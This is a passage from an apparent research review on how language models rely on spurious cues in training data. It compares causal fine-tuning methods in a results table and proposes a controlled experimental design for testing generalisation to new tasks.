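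Increasing a model's size does less to stop it relying on a cue when the training data link that cue to a particular response. The three Tülu 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, share the same supervised tuning data. Murray and colleagues added features to prompts, such as a backstory in a mathematics problem, that were associated with a particular style of response in those data. The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but all three had learned the associations. Size also made little difference when Shaib and colleagues planted sentence patterns in training data.

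When Shuieh and colleagues raised the share of training pairs with a three-word vocabulary from 10% to 90%, the accuracy of models trained with direct preference optimisation fell by 1.6 points at 3 billion parameters, 3.2 points at 8 billion and 4.2 points at 70 billion. These differences are small, but they do not suggest that the largest model was least affected by the cue.

This difference between kinds of feature makes sense. A typing error doesn't predict the answer, so reacting to it doesn't help a model in training, and a better model can learn to understand the text despite it. But using a cue that correlates with the right answer lowers the training loss for models of any size.

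Commercial models released in 2025 had similar problems. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 2+5=7?", it answered "no" in all 20 attempts, but it never answered "no" to "Can 2+5=7?". The cause is uncertain because Anthropic has not released the training data. Murray and colleagues also found that adding Anthropic's standard instructions to the prompt made such failures much less common in Claude models, so tests without those instructions may overstate how often ordinary users see them.

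Larger models can also benefit from explicit correction. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studied reward models that judge answers about images but can take the shortcut of relying on only one kind of input, such as the text. A training method to counter this raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4 points at 2 billion parameters, 6.8 at 4 billion and 10.4 at 8 billion. These models are all small, so the gain may not keep growing at larger sizes.

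### What the causal methods have tested

The table compares the main causal methods. Gains are in percentage points unless marked otherwise, and "reliance" means reliance on the spurious feature or, for GRASP, the spread of the unwanted trait.

| Method | Model | Shift tested | Baseline | Result against baseline | Reliance measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural instruction tuning | BART-large, 0.4B | New domains, new tasks | Ordinary instruction tuning | +14.8 on RTE, a new task | No |
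| Shared modules with invariance penalty | Modular networks, mostly for images | Shifted data, same tasks | Ordinary multi-task training | +5.5% on average | In part |
| Counterfactual reviews | BERT | New domains | Original reviews only | +3.6 to +5.1 | Yes |
| Causality-aware post-training | Qwen2.5, 3B | Swapped names, same task | Ordinary fine-tuning | +19.0 on PrOntoQA, −1.1 on CLadder | Yes |
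| Vernier | Qwen2.5, 7B | Related but different tasks | Model before training | +2.5 on CRASS, −0.5 on e-CARE | Yes |
| Focus instruction tuning | Llama and Mistral models | Unrelated tasks (MMLU) | Model before training | −0.8 and −0.4 | Yes, on other data |
| Causal fine-tuning | BERT | Reversed source strings, same task | Ordinary fine-tuning; weight averaging | +11.4; +1.8 | Yes |
| SHIFT, before further training | Pythia, 70M | Balanced groups, same task | Unedited classifier | +26.6 | Yes |
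| GRASP | Coding model, 32B | General questions | Ordinary fine-tuning | Misaligned answers down from 4.0% to 0% | Yes |
| Crome | Gemma 2, 9B | Other answer pairs | Ordinary reward model | +6.6 on RewardBench | In part |

Structural instruction tuning has the largest reported gain on a new type of task, but nobody measured which features that model relied on. Most of the studies that did measure this trained and tested their models on the same task.

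Vernier comes closest to combining the two measurements. Reliance on familiar names fell on both related benchmarks, but accuracy rose on only one. The focus-tuning study also tested other tasks, but the models' MMLU scores were too close to chance to show much.

### A fair test

A fair test would start with one pretrained model and hold out several whole types of task, along with closely related tasks. Wei and colleagues, for example, removed paraphrase data before testing inference. The model's pretraining data should be public. One of OLMo 2's mid-training mixes already includes FLAN, so researchers using that model would have to start from an earlier checkpoint or choose other test tasks.

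They would also plant a cue in some of the training tasks, so that they know what the model could have learned. They would then compare the causal method with several alternatives:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction tuning | The causal method adds nothing |
| Weight averaging | Any regularisation would do |
| Training on responses without instructions | The gain comes from answering in a suitable form |
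| The same number of examples from more types of task | Variety matters more than the method |
| The causal method with a random mask or graph | Extra structure helps, whether or not it is causal |

The versions in each comparison should differ only in the change being tested. They should have the same examples, number of trainable parameters and computing time, and the researchers should spend the same effort choosing settings for each. For example, structural instruction tuning adds a decoder, so its baseline would need a comparable addition. Repeating the comparison with larger versions of the same model would show whether the benefit disappears as the model grows.

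The random control for structural instruction tuning could give each instruction a fixed random mask of zeros and ones, while keeping the columns of the training table distinct. This table would still meet the mathematical condition for separating the factors, but the arrows in its causal graph would be arbitrary. The model might still do well on the training tasks by storing the information each task needs in whichever factors the mask lets through, so the comparison should use new tasks. A new instruction would get another arbitrary mask, so the learned mask should do better there if it selects the right factors. If it does no better, the causal graph is not the source of the gain.

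Every classification score should appear beside the best score possible from giving every item the same label, and each version should be trained several times. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error from the choice of test items is about 3 points on RTE, which has 277 items, and 0.5 points on matched MNLI, which has 9,815. Neither figure includes variation between training runs, which could be larger if some runs fail to learn a task at all, as seems to have happened with paraphrase detection.

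The researchers would edit the cue and a causal feature separately to measure how much the model relies on each, before and after training, on both the training tasks and the new ones. A method that raises accuracy on new tasks without reducing reliance on the cue must work in some other way. If reliance on the cue falls but accuracy doesn't rise, the cue probably wasn't what limited the model's accuracy on those tasks.

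The researchers could also test the hypothesis without any causal method, by making the food agree with the sentiment label in 50%, 70% or 90% of the training reviews and keeping everything else the same. If reliance on spurious features harms performance on new tasks, accuracy on those tasks should fall as the agreement rises. Shuieh and colleagues varied planted cues in a similar way, but tested each model on the task it was trained on.

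The new tasks should include some where food is irrelevant and some where it is the answer, such as naming the food in a review. Without the second kind, the test would not detect the harm done by ignoring food everywhere.
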